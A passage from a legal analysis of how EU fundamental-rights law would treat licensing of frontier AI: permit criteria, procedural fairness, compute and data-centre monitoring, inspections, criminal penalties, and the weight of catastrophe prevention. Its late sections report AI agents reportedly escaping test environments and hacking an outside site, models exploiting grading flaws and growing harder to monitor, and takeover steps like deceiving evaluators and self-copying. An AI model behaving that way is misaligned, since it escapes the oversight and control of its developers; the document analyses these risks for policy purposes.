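The government argues that the improvement users want may be inseparable from the danger, because the better a model is at explaining difficult biology to a student, the more it may help an attacker. A court would then have to weigh how much users lose and for how long. A delay of three months would rarely deprive anyone of much. A permanent capability limit might also seem to take little from users at first, because everyone in Europe would have the same models. After ten years, users could show what they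 had lost by pointing to what people elsewhere were doing with better models.

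## What do the licensing procedure and its enforcement do to privacy and fair procedure?

A developer that gets its licence may still have grounds to complain. It may have waited a year for an answer, or officials may have copied its files without a warrant. Its engineers may risk prison if they misjudge what a model can do. These burdens fall under separate articles of the Charter, so even a government that had justified the licence requirement would have to show that it decided applications fairly and enforced the rules lawfully.

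### Would "the model is safe" be a lawful criterion?

The most useful precedent on permit criteria is the case of AGET Iraklis, a Greek cement company controlled by the French group Lafarge. The company planned mass redundancies but could not reach an agreement with its workers. According to a press release from the Court of Justice of the European Union, the authorities could block the plan in such cases after considering the labour market, the company's situation and the interests of the national economy. The minister refused permission, and the company went to court.

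In *AGET Iraklis* (2016), the Court of Justice accepted the permit requirement in principle but objected to the criteria. The requirement did not affect the essence of business freedom, because companies could still make redundancies, and it was a suitable way to protect workers. But one criterion, protecting the national economy, was a purely economic aim, which cannot justify restricting free movement within the EU. The other two were so general that employers could not tell when the minister would refuse. The minister had to give reasons and the company could go to court, but these safeguards did not solve the problem, because the judges had no precise criteria for checking the decision.

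"The model is safe" has the same weakness. It could mean that the model normally refuses to help make a biological weapon, that nobody can trick it into helping, or that it never gives dangerous medical advice. Probably no model would meet the last standard, so the authority could refuse any application, and a court would struggle to say it was wrong. A better law would name the danger, the test and the required result. It might require that people without biological training do no better at planning certain laboratory tasks with the model than with a search engine. The authority could keep the test questions secret to stop developers from training models on them, as long as it published the method and the pass mark.

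Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests that developers might have to submit a structured argument that a training run is acceptably safe, as nuclear operators do for their plants. This suits a field with few agreed tests, because the developer can choose its evidence. But the law or published guidance would still have to specify which dangers the argument must cover and how much risk is acceptable. An emergency would not excuse leaving these points undefined, since the Court of Justice held in *AGET Iraklis* that an acute economic crisis did not change its answer to the Greek court.

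A government could reply that the case concerned a national law that hindered companies from other member states, and that the Court reviews such laws more strictly than EU legislation. The Court also devoted only one sentence to whether the criteria breached Article 16. *Freedom to conduct a business and EU labour law* calls the judgment "irretrievably bourgeois", and a later court might protect companies less. These are fair points in defence of an EU licence, but they would not much help a member state that introduced its own.

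AGET Iraklis also claimed that the Greek authorities systematically opposed redundancy plans. The Court left the Greek judges to decide whether they did, but held that a permit system could not lawfully make redundancies impossible in practice. By analogy, an AI authority that refused every application would in effect be enforcing a capability limit, and the government would have to justify the refusals as one.

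*Canal Satélite Digital SL v Administración General del Estado* (2002) concerned a Spanish rule requiring companies that sold decoders and related services for pay television to register, describe their equipment and obtain official approval. As in *Analir*, the Court of Justice required objective, non-discriminatory criteria that companies know in advance. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory, the Court also considered prior approval necessary only where later checks would come too late to be effective. Prior approval is easier to justify on this ground for publishing model weights than for hosting a model.

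Mistakes in such a scheme can be expensive for the state. Brokelmann and Martínez Lage (2004) report that Spain's Supreme Court later awarded Canal Satélite Digital 26.4 million euros for losses caused by the legislation, which breached free movement law and which Spain had failed to notify to the Commission.

### Reasons and delays

If an EU body ran the licensing system, Article 41 of the Charter would require it to handle each application impartially, fairly and within a reasonable time. The body would have to hear the developer before refusing a licence, give the developer access to its file and state the reasons for its decision. Article 41 does not bind national authorities, as the Court of Justice confirmed in *YS and Others* (2014), a case about Dutch residence permits. But national authorities must respect similar general principles when they apply EU law.

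Procedural safeguards matter most where judges defer on the science. In *Technische Universität München* (1991), a university sought relief from customs duty on a Japanese electron microscope. The Commission refused because it thought a European microscope would do the same job. The Court of Justice accepted that the Commission had discretion over technical questions, but held that this made procedural safeguards even more important. It declared the decision invalid because the Commission had not heard the university, had not given adequate reasons and had relied on a group of experts who had not been shown to know the relevant sciences. An AI authority that could not hire people able to evaluate a frontier model would risk losing in court for the same reason, even if its refusal to license the model was sensible.

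Delay can harm a developer as much as a refusal. Under *Canal Satélite Digital*, an approval procedure must not take so long or cost so much that it deters companies from going ahead. If an EU authority failed to answer an application, the developer could formally call on it to act and, if it still had no answer after two months, sue under Article 265 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union. If the developer won, the authority would have to answer but could still refuse the licence.

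A developer that challenged a refusal would also have to wait for judgment. Amazon waited more than two and a half years between its designation under the Digital Services Act and the General Court's ruling. After that long, a frontier model would be out of date. The developer could ask for a temporary order, but suspending a refusal does not grant permission, as the President of the Court of Justice explained in *Moccia Irme* (1997), a case about aid to a steel company. Judges could order other interim measures, though they would be very reluctant to let a company publish weights before they had decided whether the model was dangerous. The right to an effective remedy in Article 47 would therefore do little for a small developer unless the law provided a fast-track appeal.

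### Evidence that nobody may publish

An authority may want to withhold some of what it knows from a developer, such as an intelligence report about a terrorist group's interest in the model or a test it plans to reuse. But the developer can hardly respond to evidence it hasn't seen.

EU courts have dealt with this problem in security cases. In *ZZ* (2013), the United Kingdom had refused entry to a man with French and Algerian nationality on security grounds. The Court of Justice held that the authorities could withhold evidence where state security required it, but had to tell him the essence of the grounds against him. In *Kadi* (2013), the EU had frozen a Saudi businessman's assets on suspicion of supporting terrorism. The Court held that judges must be able to examine the secret evidence, and that if the authority will not show it to them, they must decide the case on what it has disclosed.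 It found that none of the allegations against Kadi justified freezing his assets.

The company in Lyon whose model an authority refused to license could therefore expect to learn, for example, that the model had given an amateur useful help at a particular stage of growing a pathogen, but not necessarily to see the exact questions. In *Kadi*, however, the authority had to support its accusation, while a licensing law would make the company prove that its model was acceptable. The company also could not fix the answers that had caused concern if it did not know which ones they were. For these reasons, a court might reasonably demand fuller disclosure in a licensing case, at least to a few of the company's staff under a duty of secrecy.

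Developers also have confidential information to protect. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) proposes independent audits with deep access to non-public information, such as training processes, governance records and interviews with staff. Only some of the auditors would see the most sensitive material, on the company's premises and under a confidentiality agreement. Regulators could receive the full report, while the public would see a redacted version. The company could correct factual errors but not unduly influence the conclusions. A licensing authority could copy much of this, but Article 41 would require it to let the company dispute the conclusions as well as the facts before refusing a licence.

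Secrecy is also a problem for a rival or campaign group that challenges the grant of a licence and wants to see the safety evidence. *Varec v Belgium* (2008), a dispute over a contract for tank tracks, suggests a solution. The Court of Justice held that the body reviewing the contract must have all the information, including business secrets, but may withhold confidential parts from the other side.

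### Checking who buys computing power

A training licence is hard to enforce unless the authority can find out who is training without one. It could start by requiring companies that rent out AI chips to verify their customers' identities.

Such checks engage Article 7 of the Charter, on private life, and Article 8, on personal data. Under Article 8, anyone handling personal data must do so fairly, for specified purposes, and with consent or another legitimate basis laid down by law. A chip rental company that objected to the cost of the checks would have to rely on business freedom and would face lenient review, but a customer who objected to the loss of privacy could ask the court whether the checks were strictly necessary.

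The strength of a customer's privacy complaint depends on whether registration identifies an individual. In *Schecke*, a case about publishing the names of farm subsidy recipients, the Court of Justice held that a company could claim data protection only if its name identified an individual. Registering a large AI company as the tenant of a data centre therefore reveals little that Article 8 protects, whereas registering a freelance researcher reveals a name, an address and perhaps what the researcher is working on.

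Even checks on individuals can be lawful. In *Breyer v Germany* (2020), two civil liberties activists challenged a law requiring anyone who bought a prepaid SIM card to register their name, address and date of birth. The European Court of Human Rights found no violation. The data revealed little about how people used their phones, and German law limited how long companies kept it and which authorities could obtain it. An AI law that required records only of who had rented a large number of chips, and when, would have a good chance of passing the same test.

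The authority would need to check only a few customers. If the threshold were 10^25 operations and a chip sustained 4 × 10^14 operations a second in training, one chip would take about 800 years to reach the threshold, and a thousand chips would take a little under ten months. A law could therefore exempt a student who rents eight chips for a weekend, provided it stopped large customers from dividing their orders among many accounts. A government that checked every customer would find it hard to show that this was strictly necessary.

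### Monitoring data centres

Identity checks do not show what a customer does with the chips. Belfield suggests that auditors could receive anonymised usage reports from the largest data centres. In one technique, an auditor sends a cryptographic challenge to randomly chosen chips, and a chip that fails to answer in time may be busy with an undeclared training run. The auditor learns whether the chip is in use but not what it is computing. If this works reliably, an authority that insisted on reading customers' data would have to explain why the less intrusive method was not enough.

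Monitoring a model after its release could be much more intrusive. The Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders announced in *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence* that the proposed American agency would monitor frontier systems for dangerous capabilities "at all stages of the lifecycle". Officials could do that by testing the model. If they instead read users' conversations with it, they would see the content of private communications, which may cover users' health, marriages and politics. After *Schrems*, not even preventing a catastrophe would justify generalised access to such content.

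Belfield expects frontier AI regulation to focus on five to ten of the world's biggest companies, because training is expensive and needs large, visible facilities. With so few companies regulated, the privacy burden is modest. Belfield acknowledges that the case for the proposals would be much weaker if algorithms improved significantly or developers learned to distribute training across many sites.

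If someone could train a frontier model on thousands of ordinary machines, an authority looking for secret training runs would have to watch a large part of the population. Such monitoring would be close to the blanket data retention that the Court struck down in *Digital Rights Ireland*, and the authority would have to argue for the exception that *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) allows for serious threats to national security. Monitoring would therefore become harder to justify just as the authority came to need it more. A legislature that relied on it should require a review if the number of customers covered exceeded a set number.

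### Inspecting premises

An authority would probably also want to inspect data centres and offices. Belfield mentions checks for tampering with AI chips, whose results inspectors could compare with the usage reports.

Company premises have some protection as a "home". In 1985, French competition officials searched 56 road-building companies and took several thousand documents without a judge's permission. In *Société Colas Est v France* (2002), the European Court of Human Rights found that this violated the right to respect for the home, because the officials had very broad powers with too few safeguards. However, under *Niemietz v Germany* (1992), states may have more power to enter business premises than private homes.

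In *Deutsche Bahn v Commission* (2015), the Court of Justice held that the Commission could inspect a company without a warrant because the EU courts could fully review the inspection afterwards. But the Commission had told its inspectors in advance about a second suspicion that the inspection decision did not mention, and they found documents relating to it. The Court therefore annulled two further inspection decisions. Under this ruling, an AI inspector sent to count chips could not search the legal department's emails. The American bill would give officials complete access to AI labs, which would be very difficult to defend in either court if they could use it at any time without stating a purpose.

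People questioned by inspectors may also have a right to silence. In *DB v Consob* (2021), the Italian financial regulator had fined a man 50,000 euros for failing to cooperate, partly because he would not answer questions about suspected insider dealing. The Court of Justice held that individuals may stay silent if their answers could establish that they are liable for a criminal offence or for an administrative penalty of a criminal nature. Companies have a narrower right, under which they must answer factual questions but need not admit an infringement. A licensing law that threatened engineers with prison would therefore make it harder for safety inspectors to get frank answers from them. Legislators could partly avoid this by forbidding prosecutors to use what engineers told inspectors during a routine safety evaluation.

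### Prison for training a model

The American bill would allow prison terms of up to 20 years for the worst offenders and, according to Wilkins, could ban individual employees from the industry for 10 years. To introduce prison terms, the EU would have to adopt a directive requiring member states to create the offences, rather than put the terms in a regulation. Article 49 of the Charter would apply to those offences.

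Article 49 forbids punishing people for something that was not an offence when they did it. The law must also define offences clearly enough for people to know what it forbids. An engineer can calculate whether a training run will exceed 10^25 operations, but the definition of superintelligence is much harder to apply. It covers systems that outperform humans and also any system able to plan and carry out the destruction or disempowerment of humanity, as Stan reports. An engineer may not know before training whether a model will have that ability, and nobody can safely run a complete test for it. The sponsors compared their penalties to those for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, although people who develop nuclear weapons know what they are building.

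A prosecutor would cite *Cantoni v France* (1996), in which a supermarket manager had been convicted of selling products, such as vitamin C, that only pharmacists could sell. The law defined medicines in rather general terms, but the Strasbourg court found no violation because people in a trade can be expected to take special care and get legal advice. That argument would work quite well against a company that ignored clear warnings from its own tests, but badly against one that took expert advice and was told that nobody knew. A licensing law would be safer if it punished only people who acted intentionally or with serious negligence. The Court of Justice accepted "serious negligence" as clear enough in *Intertanko* (2008), a case about pollution from ships.

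Article 49 also prohibits penalties that are disproportionate to the offence. In case C-655/21 (2023), which concerned a clothing trader accused of trademark offences, the Court of Justice rejected a Bulgarian minimum sentence of five years because it could apply to minor cases and judges had no adequate way to reduce it. A maximum of 20 years is easier to defend, since a judge can impose much less on someone who filed an application late. A long minimum sentence would probably fail unless the offence covered only deliberate and very dangerous conduct.

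### Bans on working in the industry

An engineer banned from AI work could rely on Article 15 of the Charter, which protects the right to work and to pursue a freely chosen occupation. Unlike Article 16, it does not qualify that right by referring to national laws and practices. The closest Strasbourg case is *Sidabras and Džiautas v Lithuania* (2004), in which Lithuania barred former KGB officers from many private-sector jobs for ten years. The court found that this breached the ban on discrimination read together with the right to private life, partly because the law did not adequately distinguish private jobs from state service and took effect long after the applicants had left the KGB.

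A ban on someone who had knowingly trained an illegal model would be easier to justify, since it would follow from the person's own conduct and relate directly to the danger. Its scope would matter more than its length. An engineer banned from training frontier models would still have plenty of other work, but a ban from "the AI industry" might exclude a programmer from most software jobs. A court would probably find that excessive for a junior employee who had followed instructions.

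The sponsors also proposed a "corporate death penalty", which according to MeriTalk would force a company to dissolve, cancel its charter and stop doing business permanently. When a government is accused of destroying the essence of business freedom, its usual answer is that the company can still do something else, and this penalty would weaken that answer. French criminal law allows dissolution for companies that people set up, or diverted from their purpose, to commit serious crimes. A court might accept it for a company that existed to train banned models in secret, but probably not for a large software company in which one team had broken the rules.

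### Lighter ways to run a licence

Legislators could make several choices that would reduce the burden on these rights without giving up the licence:

- The authority could accept safety tests that another member state's authority has already carried out. *Canal Satélite Digital* forbids approval schemes that essentially duplicate earlier checks.
- It could keep evaluators with a stake in the outcome off the case. In *August Wolff* (2019), the Court of Justice annulled a decision on a medicine because the main assessor worked for the national agency that had already refused to renew the medicine's authorisation.
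- It could keep the register of computing customers closed to the public. In *Luxembourg Business Registers* (2022), the Court struck down an EU rule that gave everyone access to information about companies' owners.
- Inspectors who copied a shared server could seal the copy until any complaint had been decided. In *Bernh Larsen Holding v Norway* (2013), the Strasbourg court relied partly on this safeguard when it let tax officials take a copy containing several companies' data.
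- A work ban could leave people other jobs in their field. In *Fries* (2017), the Court of Justice upheld a rule that stopped airline pilots from flying passengers or cargo commercially after 65, noting that they could still fly empty aircraft and train other pilots.

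## How much weight does preventing an AI catastrophe carry?

A government defending an AI licence would argue mainly that it is needed to prevent a catastrophe. European judges would readily accept that aim, but how far they let the government restrict rights would depend on how it described the harm and how good its evidence was.

### Security, health and life

Preventing a biological attack serves both public health and public security. If an outbreak could overwhelm hospitals and the police, the government could also invoke national security and the right to life of the people who might die. These aims overlap, and a careful legislature would name more than one of them in the law.

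National security carries the most weight, but the EU legislature cannot easily rely on it, because Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union leaves it solely to the member states. An EU licence would probably rest on the EU's power to harmonise its internal market. That power was the basis for tightening EU firearms rules after the Paris attacks of 2015, and the Court of Justice upheld the new rules in *Czech Republic v Parliament and Council* (2019), even though the Commission had not prepared an impact assessment. A member state with its own licence could invoke national security directly, but that alone would not exempt it from EU law.

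If a government relies on the right to life, judges have to weigh the developer's rights against those of possible victims, because Article 52(1) of the Charter allows restrictions that protect the rights of others. A developer could object that this turns every safety rule into a fundamental right. *La Quadrature du Net* (2020) gives that objection some support. Governments argued in that case that the right to security in Article 6 of the Charter obliged them to require the storage of communications data. The Court of Justice replied that Article 6 does not require states to take specific measures against crime, though it accepted that other Charter rights can create duties to protect people.

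### How the Court of Justice grades aims

In *La Quadrature du Net*, the Court of Justice of the European Union also ranked national security above the fight against serious crime, because national security concerns threats that could destabilise a whole country. Campaign groups and others had challenged French and Belgian laws that made communications companies keep data on everyone's contacts and movements. EU law normally forbids such blanket storage, but the Court's *Press Release No 123/20* (2020) explains that a state may order it when facing a serious threat to national security that is "genuine and present or foreseeable".

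The ruling in *CJEU Joined Cases C-511/18, C-512/18 and C-520/18* allows the exception only if the state shows that the threat exists. SCL's *General retention of data is permitted only for national security concerns* (2020) notes that companies may keep the data only for as long as strictly necessary, although the state can extend the period if the threat continues. A court or independent body must also be able to review the order.

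An AI-assisted attack that could shut down a country's power grid would qualify as a threat to national security, whereas a rise in AI-assisted fraud probably would not, however large the losses. Because the threat need only be foreseeable, a government does not have to wait for an attack. But in *Commissioner of An Garda Síochána* (2022), the Court required the threat to be distinguishable from the general and permanent risk of serious crime or unrest. A government that argued only that AI becomes more capable every year would be describing a permanent condition. Its case would be stronger if it named an ability that evaluators had measured in current models and explained who might use it.

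The time limit gives a government another reason to prefer a renewable pause to a permanent capability limit.

Public health also takes precedence over economic considerations, as the Court of First Instance (now the General Court) held in *Artegodan v Commission* (2002). Several manufacturers had sued after the Commission ordered member states in March 2000 to withdraw the marketing authorisations for a group of anti-obesity drugs. The manufacturers still won, because the court found that the Commission had exceeded its powers and that a mere change in the consensus about whether the drugs worked did not justify withdrawing them. The authorities needed evidence solid enough to raise reasonable doubts about the drugs, even if it did not settle the scientific question.

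Under an interim order in the same litigation, available on BAILII, public health likewise comes first, but a mere reference to it does not excuse a court from examining the circumstances. An AI authority that withdrew a licence because opinion in the field had become more pessimistic, without any new finding about the model, would risk losing as the Commission did. It would be better placed to refuse a first licence, since under medicines law the company must prove its case at that stage.

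A mistake of this kind might not make the authority liable for damages. Artegodan later sought damages, and the General Court rejected the claim in 2010, partly because the rules were complex enough to make the Commission's error excusable.

### What the right to life obliges states to do

Article 2 of the ECHR restricts killing by the state, but it also creates a positive obligation, a duty to protect people's lives from other dangers. The leading judgment on dangerous activities is the European Court of Human Rights' *Öneryıldız v. Turkey* (2004). Maşallah Öneryıldız lived with twelve relatives in a slum beside a municipal rubbish tip in Istanbul. In May 1991 experts reported that methane from the waste could explode and that the tip had no system to prevent it. The city council and two district councils tried to have the report set aside. When a local mayor asked a court to close the tip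 in 1992, the city opposed the request. The methane exploded on 28 April 1993, and a landslide of refuse buried about ten homes and killed 39 people, including nine of Öneryıldız's relatives.

The court found that Turkey had violated the right to life. States must have rules for the licensing, operation, security and supervision of a dangerous activity, and those rules must suit its risks. Turkey had safety rules for rubbish tips, but this tip did not meet them and no authority made it comply. The authorities knew or should have known of a real and immediate risk, and a gas-extraction system would not have been an excessive burden. The court added that warning the residents would not have been enough. By the same reasoning, a state that knew a model was dangerous could hardly fulfil its duty just by making the developer publish the risks.

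Everyone in that case knew that methane can explode, but the science was less certain in *Cannavacciuolo and Others v. Italy* (European Court of Human Rights, 2025). For decades, criminal groups, businesses and private individuals had illegally dumped, buried and burned waste in the Terra dei Fuochi ("Land of Fires"), a part of Campania with about 2.9 million inhabitants. In 1997 an informer told a parliamentary commission that hazardous waste was buried there, and the state kept his statement secret until 2013. Studies found high cancer rates in parts of the area. Italy argued that nobody had proved the pollution caused any particular applicant's illness.

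The court did not require that proof. The authorities had long known of the general danger, and one of their most important duties was to investigate how serious it was. If uncertainty cancelled the duty to protect people, a state could escape that duty by never investigating. The court noted that the US Navy had taken precautions for its staff in the area in 2011, when information was limited. It found no systematic Italian effort to identify the polluted areas before 2013, and held that Italy had violated Article 2.

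According to FTB Chambers' *Putting Out Fires* (2025), the judgment against Italy was the first in which the European Court of Human Rights found a violation of Article 2 in a case about environmental pollution. The court told Italy, among other things, to draw up a comprehensive strategy and set up independent monitoring (*Judgment concerning Italy*, 2025).

*Cannavacciuolo* helps a government that wants to act before scientists agree about the dangers of AI. But the uncertainty in that case was narrower. Toxic waste was present in Campania and some of the substances it released were known to cause cancer, whereas experts disagree about whether some of the dangers of AI exist at all.

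The threat was more diffuse in the European Court of Human Rights' *Case of Verein KlimaSeniorinnen Schweiz and Others v Switzerland* (2024). An association of more than 2,000 older Swiss women and four individual women complained that Switzerland was doing too little about climate change, which makes deadly heatwaves more frequent. The court did not decide whether Article 2 applied. It examined the association's complaint under Article 8, on private and family life, which imposes largely the same duties. It found violations of Article 8 and of the right of access to a court, as the Council of Europe's *Three climate change rulings from the European Court of Human Rights* (2024) reports.

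The court held that climate protection should carry considerable weight against competing interests because the effects of climate change are severe and may become irreversible. It gave states wide discretion over how to meet their climate targets, but less over what targets to set and whether to combat climate change at all.

Supporters of AI licensing could argue that an AI catastrophe would be at least as hard to reverse as climate change. However, the court also relied on a broad scientific consensus and on commitments that states had accepted under the Paris Agreement. The nearest AI equivalent to the UN climate panel's reports is the *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio and colleagues, 2025), which recorded wide disagreement about how likely people are to lose control of AI. AI has no equivalent of the Paris Agreement, though *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reports that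 the EU is renewing its push for a global pact. A court would therefore probably leave states much more freedom to decide how seriously to take the threat from AI.

### Could the right to life require a licence?

Campaigners could quote *Öneryıldız* on the need for rules about licensing, a point the court repeated in *KlimaSeniorinnen*. But all three judgments leave the choice of means largely to the state, so an EU country could answer that the AI Act's existing duties, backed by the Commission's powers, are enough.

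The claim would be stronger against a state that had no binding rules for frontier models, or that had rules but did not enforce them, as Turkey did with its rules for rubbish tips. Uuk summarises an open letter in which three civil society groups and their supporters complain that the AI Act's most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. If the authorities never checked those declarations, the Act would begin to resemble Turkey's unenforced rules.

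Claimants would also struggle to have a case heard before any harm had occurred. The Strasbourg court accepts people as victims of a future violation only in highly exceptional cases, and they must produce convincing evidence that it will affect them personally. The four Swiss women failed this test even though they had suffered in heatwaves. Someone who fears an AI-assisted pandemic is in no more danger than anyone else. The court let the Swiss association bring a claim, but in *Cannavacciuolo* it limited that exception to climate cases and refused to hear the Italian associations' claims. A group campaigning on AI safety would probably fail for the same reason.

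Relatives of people who died in an AI-assisted attack would have a much better chance, and their case would depend on what the authorities had known. In *Tagayeva v Russia* (2017), on the Beslan school siege, the court found a violation because the authorities had fairly specific information that terrorists would attack a school in the area and did too little. The state did not need to know who the victims would be. A British claimant could cite published government tests of what frontier models can do, as Öneryıldız cited the expert report of 1991, and those tests would make it harder for the government to say that it did not know.

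These judgments are much stronger authority for allowing a state to require licences than for obliging it to do so. If a state has good evidence that an activity threatens lives, licensing it is an ordinary way to fulfil the duty under Article 2, and a developer could not easily portray the licence as an extreme measure. However, the duty does not suspend other people's rights. In *Osman v United Kingdom* (1998), the court stressed that the police must respect the legal limits on their powers when protecting people from a known threat, and the same would apply to an AI authority. The judgments support a capability limit less than a licence, because none of the three required a state to stop a lawful activity altogether.

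### Conjecture and residual risk

EU law requires some evidence that a risk is real, however large the possible harm. Otherwise, a government could justify almost anything by imagining a large enough disaster. The main case concerns virginiamycin, an antibiotic made by Pfizer that farmers added to feed to make animals grow faster. The Council banned it in 1998, fearing that resistant bacteria would pass from animals to people. The EU's scientific advisers had found no immediate risk to public health in Denmark, which had asked for the ban. The Court of First Instance (2002) nevertheless upheld the ban and explained when the EU may act on the precautionary principle, which lets authorities take protective measures before the science is certain.

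According to passages of the judgment quoted in *Precautionary Principle*, a review of the court's case law, the EU institutions did not need conclusive evidence that the risk was real or of how serious the harm would be. But they could not take "a purely hypothetical approach to the risk" based on scientifically unverified conjecture. Before acting, they had to assess the probability and severity of the harm. The court also ruled out aiming for zero risk, since no product can meet that standard.

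The Council could depart from its scientific advisers only because it had other evidence of comparable scientific quality. Similarly, an AI authority could refuse a licence for a model that the AI Act's scientific panel, which advises the Commission, considered acceptable, but it would need evidence of that quality. A politician's statement that the panel had been complacent would not be enough.

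Germany's Federal Constitutional Court addressed very unlikely disasters in its *Kalkar* decision of 8 August 1978 (case 2 BvL 8/77). A farmer had challenged the permit for a fast breeder, then a new kind of nuclear reactor. The administrative court in Münster asked whether parliament could leave the licensing of such a reactor to a general clause in the Atomic Energy Act, and the Constitutional Court upheld the clause. The court required the best possible protection against danger, so that the authorities could license a reactor only if, on the current state of science and technology, serious damage was practically excluded. It did not require absolute certainty, because that would rule out almost every use of technology, and it held that everyone has to live with the residual risk.

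In *Kalkar*, the court held that the constitution allowed parliament to accept the residual risk of nuclear power, but it left parliament to decide whether to use nuclear power. The ruling did not create a right to expose others to small dangers, although opponents of AI licensing sometimes treat residual risk as such a right. The Kalkar reactor, finished in 1985, never produced electricity, and politicians abandoned the project in 1991.

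The *Kalkar* standard would also be difficult for AI developers to meet. Reactor designers can calculate how parts fail and add barriers, but AI developers have no accepted method for showing that a catastrophe from a frontier model is practically excluded. A law that required them to show this would in effect limit capabilities, and under *Pfizer* the legislature could not aim for zero risk either.

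The AI Act already accepts some risk from high-risk systems, such as those used to run infrastructure. Teichmann explains in *Risk, Reasonableness and Residual Harm under the EU AI Act* that providers must reduce the remaining risk to an acceptable level. He compares this with the rule in safety regulation that risk should be as low as reasonably practicable, which means a company must keep reducing it until the burden of going further would far outweigh the benefit. The Act sets no figure for what is acceptable when a system threatens rights such as privacy. Agreeing on a figure for a catastrophe would be even harder, but a licensing law could at least state which abilities a system may not have without specified safeguards.

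### What tests and incidents show

Some of the evidence about AI goes well beyond conjecture. In *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* (December 2026), the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported that these two OpenAI models had compromised a simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The institute had hardened the network and planted no way in. GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was 168 dollars. An earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded, and no model had beaten the institute's smaller, weakly defended network until April 2026.

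The conditions favoured the models. The institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models extra access at the start. A developer would raise all of this in court. The missing safeguards matter less if a model's weights are published, because other people can then remove the safeguards themselves. For a hosted model, the authority would have to show that attackers could get past them. The lack of defenders is unrealistic for large banks, which watch their networks around the clock, but may be realistic for a small hospital or water company.

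With these qualifications, the test would very probably satisfy *Pfizer*, because it measured a real ability rather than a hypothetical one. But it does not show that this ability could cause a catastrophe. A government relying on national security would need evidence about the steps between breaking into a company's network and disabling a country's power supply for weeks. A developer could add that defenders can use the same ability to find and repair weaknesses, so refusing a licence might leave some networks less safe.

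The evidence on biological weapons is less direct. In *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), Anthropic announced stricter safeguards for its model Claude Opus 4 because it could not rule out that the model would significantly help people with basic technical training to make such weapons. It had not concluded that the model would. An authority could cite such a statement against the company that made it, since the company evidently considered the risk serious enough to spend money on. Like the US Navy's precautions in Campania, the safeguards were a sensible response to incomplete information, but they do not show how many more people could make a weapon. A government planning to refuse licences on this ground should measure that itself.

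The incidents of 2026 raise a separate concern about whether developers can control their own systems. The European Commission is looking into reports that OpenAI's and Anthropic's AI agents reached outside organisations during testing, according to Jahangir (2026), in *Is Europe Ready for Advanced AI?*. In one incident, OpenAI agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share models. Uuk reports that Henna Virkkunen, the Commission's head of technology policy, warned that such incidents are likely to recur. In November the Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where the EU was affected and how they had changed their safety practices. It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

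A court would want to see the companies' answers before drawing conclusions. If an agent leaves its test environment because engineers configured the environment badly, the incident is evidence of poor security. It is better evidence that a more capable model might escape control if the agent left to complete a task after its developers had told it to stay inside. A judge can seldom tell the two cases apart from press reports. After *Cannavacciuolo*, though, the gaps in the record are a reason for the authorities to keep investigating.

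The incidents reportedly happened while the agents were still being tested, which also bears on suitability, because a deployment licence might not have prevented them. Rules on how companies contain models during development would address the problem more directly. Jahangir notes that scientific advisers have called for stronger oversight of models that companies develop for internal use. A government that cited the incidents to defend a deployment licence would have to explain the connection.

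### Forecasts of an AI takeover

An AI takeover, in which AI systems gain power over people and cannot be stopped, would be the worst of these catastrophes, but the evidence for it is mostly expert judgment. Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI from human feedback, told an audience in Toronto in November 2026 that he saw "a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years" (Forbes Australia, *'Sock puppets'*, 2026). He worries that training rewards models more for high scores than for helping people, and that models are learning to exploit flaws in the grading.

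Other researchers expect slower change. In Dwarkesh Patel's published debate *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (November 2026), Ege Erdil put the chance that AI would rapidly improve itself and surpass every human expert before 2029 at about 20 per cent. Even this would not be a takeover. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (November 2026), Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan accept that AI is transformative and may automate much AI research, but do not assume that this leads to superintelligence. They argue that the pace of AI's effects will depend more on people and organisations than on what models can do.

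Sceptics have a serious legal argument. Nobody has observed an AI takeover, so there are no past cases from which to estimate its probability, and forecasters can disagree indefinitely. If judges accepted a takeover forecast because the harm would be enormous, they would find it hard to reject any other prediction of human extinction. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan also call society's resilience the most neglected defence against AI risks. A developer could argue in court that better network security and stronger institutions are less restrictive alternatives to a licence. The government would have to show that these would not work as well. That may be true for an attack that spreads in hours, but it is less obvious for slower dangers.

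Supporters of licensing can reply that under *Pfizer* the Council could act on evidence of a mechanism by which resistance could spread, without waiting for patients to die. The German gene technology judgment likewise let parliament act on a danger that nobody had proved. A government could try to provide similar evidence for an AI takeover by breaking it into steps that researchers can test, such as deceiving evaluators, avoiding monitoring or copying itself to other machines. But evidence for the separate steps does not establish that a model could complete all of them in the real world, against people trying to stop it.

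A court would probably not dismiss takeover forecasts as pure conjecture, because qualified researchers hold them and can point to mechanisms that others have partly tested. But it probably would not accept the forecasts alone as grounds for a permanent capability limit. They would more easily support compulsory testing, secure containment during training and incident reporting, which would also produce the evidence the forecasts lack. How a court would rule on a temporary pause is harder to predict. A government could defend a pause more easily if it had already found in its own tests that models escape controls like those companies use, and if the law said what researchers had to find out before the pause could end.

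## Which rights outweigh which AI restrictions?

A court that accepts both the danger of AI and the burden of a licence still has to compare them. European judges often do this in a few sentences, without explaining how they graded either one. In *On Balancing and Subsumption* (2003), the German legal philosopher Robert Alexy proposed a formula that splits the comparison into separate judgments. The formula helps identify what the two sides in an AI case would disagree about, though it cannot predict the ruling.

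### The weight formula

Alexy starts from a rule that many courts follow in some form: the more a measure damages a right, the more important its aim must be. He grades the right and the aim on the same three factors.

Intensity is the damage the measure does to the right or, on the other side, the damage to the aim if the measure were not taken. Abstract weight is the importance of the right or aim apart from the facts of the case. Life, for example, weighs more than the general freedom to do as one likes. Intensity and abstract weight each score 1 if light, 2 if moderate and 4 if serious. Reliability, the quality of the evidence, scores 1 if the evidence is certain or reliable, 1/2 if it is plausible, and 1/4 if it is merely not evidently false.

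The formula multiplies the three scores on each side and divides the right's total by the aim's:

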